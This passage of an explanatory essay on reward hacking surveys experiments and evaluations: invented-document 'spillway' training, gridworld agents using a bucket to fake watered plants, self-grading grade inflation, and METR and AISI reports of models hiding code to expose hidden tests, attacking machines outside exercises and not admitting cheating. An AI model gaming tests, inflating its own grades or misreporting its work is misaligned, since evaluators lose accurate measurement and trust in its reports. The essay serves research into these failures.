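Before this training, the researchers fed the model about 5.2 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) of invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with a spillway motivation, mixed with ordinary web text. They then gave it a "warm start" on 200 other problems, with examples in which PRISM-4 reasons that its wish for a score is unsatisfied and decides to hack. The prompt described the model as unsatisfied during the reinforcement learning that followed, which used 93 problems, and as satisfied on ten held-out problems.

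A comparison experiment used inoculation prompting, which instructs the model during training to perform the hack so that it is less likely to learn to do so unasked.

| Training method | Hacking rate on the held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and warm start | About 10% |
| Spillway documents, no warm start | About 100% |
| Best prompt that asked for hacking in general | About 50% |
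| Prompt that named the exact hack | About 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with the prompts is unfair, because only the spillway models had extra training beforehand. The warm start also used the same hack that the later training rewarded, whereas in practice developers who knew the hack in advance could probably detect and penalise it. Because every training problem was faulty, the experiment couldn't show whether a satisfied model remains as capable as an unsatisfied one.

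It is also unclear whether the model learned a motive. At the start of reinforcement learning, it already hacked about 40 per cent of the time when the prompt called it unsatisfied and almost never when the prompt called it satisfied. The warm start contained no examples of a satisfied PRISM-4, but the sample that the researchers published includes reasoning that a satisfied PRISM-4 would write the correct program. The model may simply have learned to hack under one prompt and not the other. Commenters asked for runs with two unrelated labels in place of "satisfied" and "unsatisfied", and for a warm start without the documents. If unrelated labels worked as well, the low hacking rate would not be evidence of satiation.

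## What experiments with working systems show

The spillway experiment measured how often a model hacks faulty tests. Its designers weren't trying to find out whether an agent will blind itself for a reward that it can earn only once. A direct test of that claim would need four things:

- a reward that the agent can receive at most once
- a way to fake success
- a loss of information that comes with the fake and could matter to the agent
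- a way to tell whether the agent chose to fake, as opposed to stumbling on the fake or repeating a habit

Running the same task with a fake that doesn't block the agent's view would also help. If the agent faked less often when the fake did block its view, the loss of information would be deterring it. None of the following experiments meets all four conditions, and none tests information avoidance under a one-time reward.

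### Agents in small grids

*AIXIjs*, which also contains the test with the noise source, demonstrates an agent taking control of its reward. An approximation of AIXI walks through a maze, looking for a reward dispenser. One tile in the maze lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>, the largest whole number the program can safely use. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches for the dispenser as usual until the tile comes within that range. It then heads straight for the tile and does nothing useful after reaching it.

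The demonstration is an illustration and reports no measured rates. The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stood on it, so its model of the maze must already include the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore doesn't show how an agent would discover a delusion box. The fake reward is also so large and frequent that the agent's patience and confidence hardly matter. If the tile and the dispenser each gave a reward of 1 and only the first reward counted, the agent would choose between them by speed and reliability. It would lose no information either way, because the tile replaces the reward without changing the agent's view of the maze.

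*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an environment closer to the delusion box, a garden of tomato plants. The agent waters a plant by walking over it, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward at each step depends on how many plants look watered. Stepping on one particular square puts a bucket over the agent's head, which makes every plant look watered. A separate score, which the agent never receives, tracks how many plants are actually watered.

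The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated this with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, so they got a high reward but a poor hidden score.

The bucket does blind the agent. An unattended plant has an even chance of drying out within about 23 steps, and an agent under the bucket can't see it happen. But the agent has no use for that information, since it can stay where it is until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps, and collect the maximum reward at each one. This makes it an example of Ring and Orseau's agent with repeated rewards. If it instead earned a single reward for a garden that looked watered at the last step, it could watch the plants for 99 steps and put the bucket on for one. (Leike and colleagues did not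 test this version.)

It is also hard to say that these agents chose a fake over the real thing, because they found by trial and error that one square gives high reward. Leike and colleagues themselves ask how the agent should know that the square isn't an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler that waters everything. This objection doesn't apply to Ring and Orseau's agent, which knows what its box does.

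### Language models in the same garden

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models into a text version of the garden without training them on it. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Average observed reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
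| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the large gaps for the two GPT models consistent with exploiting the observations. The scores fit that description, but they are weak evidence that the models chose to do so. The prompt showed the models the grid, their own character and the available moves, but did not describe the goal or the reward. A model that went to the bucket and stayed there would have earned close to 55. GPT-5-mini earned about a quarter of that, so it may have moved onto the square only occasionally and by chance. Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently never did, since its two scores are the same.

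Training might have made the behaviour clearer, but Çağatan and Zhao did not train any models in the garden. In the grids where they did train models, smaller ones with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters tended to settle on the first strategy that earned a reward. For example, in a boat race that rewards crossing arrows in the right direction, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. The larger of these models earned a reward of about 22 this way and made almost no progress around the track.

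That is gaming rather than tampering, but it is relevant to Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box. A model that settles on the first thing that works would use the bucket if it found the bucket before learning to water, and otherwise might never find it.

### Single rewards and survival in the grids

Several other grids in Leike and colleagues' collection do have a reward that the agent can earn only once. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point for each step. None of these grids lets the agent fake reaching the goal, but two of them are relevant to self-preservation.

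In one experiment, the route to the goal passes through a corridor square where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being held until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables this interruption. A2C learned to press the button first, like the robot that finds shelter before it fakes its image, except that A2C was pursuing a real goal. Rainbow, which learns differently, ignored the interruptions, as earlier theoretical work had predicted. Whether a trained agent protects its single reward can therefore depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

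The other grid is an island, where falling into the water also ends the episode. Çağatan and Zhao found that models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water when trained there. Judging by their written reasoning, the models mistook water for the goal, probably because entering either one ends the episode. The penalties also played a part, since a short episode incurs fewer of them, so the behavior partly resembles that of the robot that drives into the river to stop its losses. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model reached the real goal almost every time, but other runs at that size did not.

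Good behaviour can also come from a mistake. In the corridor grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting interruption. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect. When the square stopped it, the model concluded that it must have picked up the item.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested their theorem about tampering on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds. In each round the model answered a question and received a reward between 0 and 1, and the researchers then adjusted the model to make well-rewarded output more likely. They compared three conditions:

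- *Control*: an external score for the answer sets the reward.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its own answer, but the external score still sets the reward.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade is the reward.

On the summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control its accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. Under Selfgrade it was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Under Honest it was about 0.55 for summaries, and close to zero or negative for the other two tasks. Selfgrade and Honest used the same prompts, so Africa and Ting can attribute the difference between them, about 0.37 of the inflation for summaries, to control over the reward.

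The 0.55 figure may exaggerate how overconfident the models were. The accuracy of a summary was measured by how much its wording overlapped with a reference summary, and even a good summary usually scores well below 1 on that measure. The low accuracy under Selfgrade isn't surprising, because nothing in that condition rewarded a good answer. Even so, Mistral got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

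In some ways a single round resembles a one-time reward. Each answer can earn at most 1, and the model can fake success by writing down a high grade. A false grade takes no less time than an honest one, so its advantage is reliability. That is also the remaining motive for a robot that doesn't discount future rewards. Africa and Ting similarly suggest that the summaries were worst affected because a sure reward is more attractive when honest success is uncertain.

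But a model that fakes a grade loses no information, because it has read the article whatever grade it gives. The training also reinforced high grades directly, so the models could have learned to give them without any plan to obtain reward. Africa and Ting caution that their models were small and the tampering very simple. They add that removing the link between grade and reward may not stop a model that understands its situation better from inflating its grades, since it could do so to win people's trust or influence whether they deploy it.

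### One reward per attempt

Much of the training of current language models resembles the one-time case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a single reward at the end of an episode as standard practice. When a model writes a program, for instance, the reward may be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, so the model is rewarded at most once per attempt.

Basic training methods of this kind reinforce the action at step *t* according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow:

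$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the only reward is the final one, *r<sub>T</sub>*, and γ = 1, every action in the attempt has the same return, *r<sub>T</sub>*. A model whose goal was this reward would therefore cheat to make the reward more likely, not to save time.

How closely a model resembles an agent rewarded at most once depends on where an episode ends. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may span several conversations. A model that regarded its whole deployment as one episode would have much more time to secure its reward, and so more reason to consider drastic measures. A model that also cared about its reward in later episodes would be an agent with repeated rewards, however few it received in each episode.

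None of these results show that a model has the reward as a goal, because the reward is only part of the procedure that adjusts the model.

### Cheating in evaluations

Evaluators have plenty of evidence that current models cheat. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

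The cheating was common enough to make the measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. It also believes that how often a model cheats depends partly on the wording of prompts and tasks.

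The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

The models in these tests have to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. Like a proof, a flag is hard to fake, because an invented string won't pass. The models instead looked for the real flag, or a published solution, in places off limits to them. They searched the internet, attacked machines outside the exercise and probed the evaluation software.

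This kind of cheating is almost the reverse of the blindness that Ring and Orseau predicted for the goal-seeking agent. These models sought information they were not supposed to have, and their own view of the task stayed intact because success was tested outside the model.

In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The theory would predict this behavior from an agent that wanted only to pass, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether the model had that motive or was simply persistent.

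AISI questioned the models afterwards, but their answers don't settle the matter. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

### Whether trained models seek reward

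Alexander Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever processes in an agent led to it, and is not, in general, what the trained agent tries to maximise. If a robot receives reward for picking up rubbish, training reinforces its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to go and get it. Likewise, a robot rewarded for building bridges might have learned to pursue building itself. If offered a photograph to tape over its lens, it would then ignore the photograph and keep building.

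*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known case of this kind as an example. An agent received reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. This supports Turner's general point, but a small game-playing agent is weak evidence about language models, which can read about how people train them.

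Redwood Research argues that such models could well come to seek reward, because wanting reward is one simple goal that works in every training task. Seeking reward for its own sake also takes less reasoning than earning it only to further a hidden long-term plan. During training, a model with such a plan would never need the part about when to stop cooperating, so that part might gradually disappear.

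The same argument applies to several related motives, which Redwood Research calls "fitness-seeking". A model might care only about the return on its current action, or it might want developers to deploy it, even if that means less reward. Redwood Research thinks some current models already show signs of something like reward-seeking, but considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. It also accepts that a model with a mix of more specific motives could perform just as well in training.

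Turner and Redwood Research disagree less than it seems, because Turner denies that trained agents seek reward by default and Redwood Research claims only that some may. The cheating that METR and AISI found is consistent with both positions. A model may search for hidden tests because its goal is to pass, or because searching for them was often rewarded in training. Redwood Research classifies a fixed habit of copying in the answers to faulty tests as reward hacking, not fitness-seeking.

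To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to create a situation where they lead to different behaviour. One approach is to change what the model believes about its reward. A model that wants reward should change its behaviour if it comes to believe something else earns it, while a habit should persist. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, have proposed measuring reward-seeking by giving models contrasting beliefs.

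Redwood Research suggests another approach, the "honest test". Developers give a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and truthfully tell it so. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should, in theory, set its reward to the maximum, even if it realises that the developers may then not deploy it.

If the reward could be given only once, an honest test would have everything a direct test needs except the loss of information. A designer could add that loss by letting the model claim the reward only if it overwrites everything it would read during the rest of the task, then comparing this with a version in which it overwrites only the reward. Redwood Research does not propose this variation. The main difficulty is getting the model to believe the offer. A model that suspects a trick may leave its reward alone regardless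 of what it wants, and developers who trained it to pass such tests might only teach it to distrust them.
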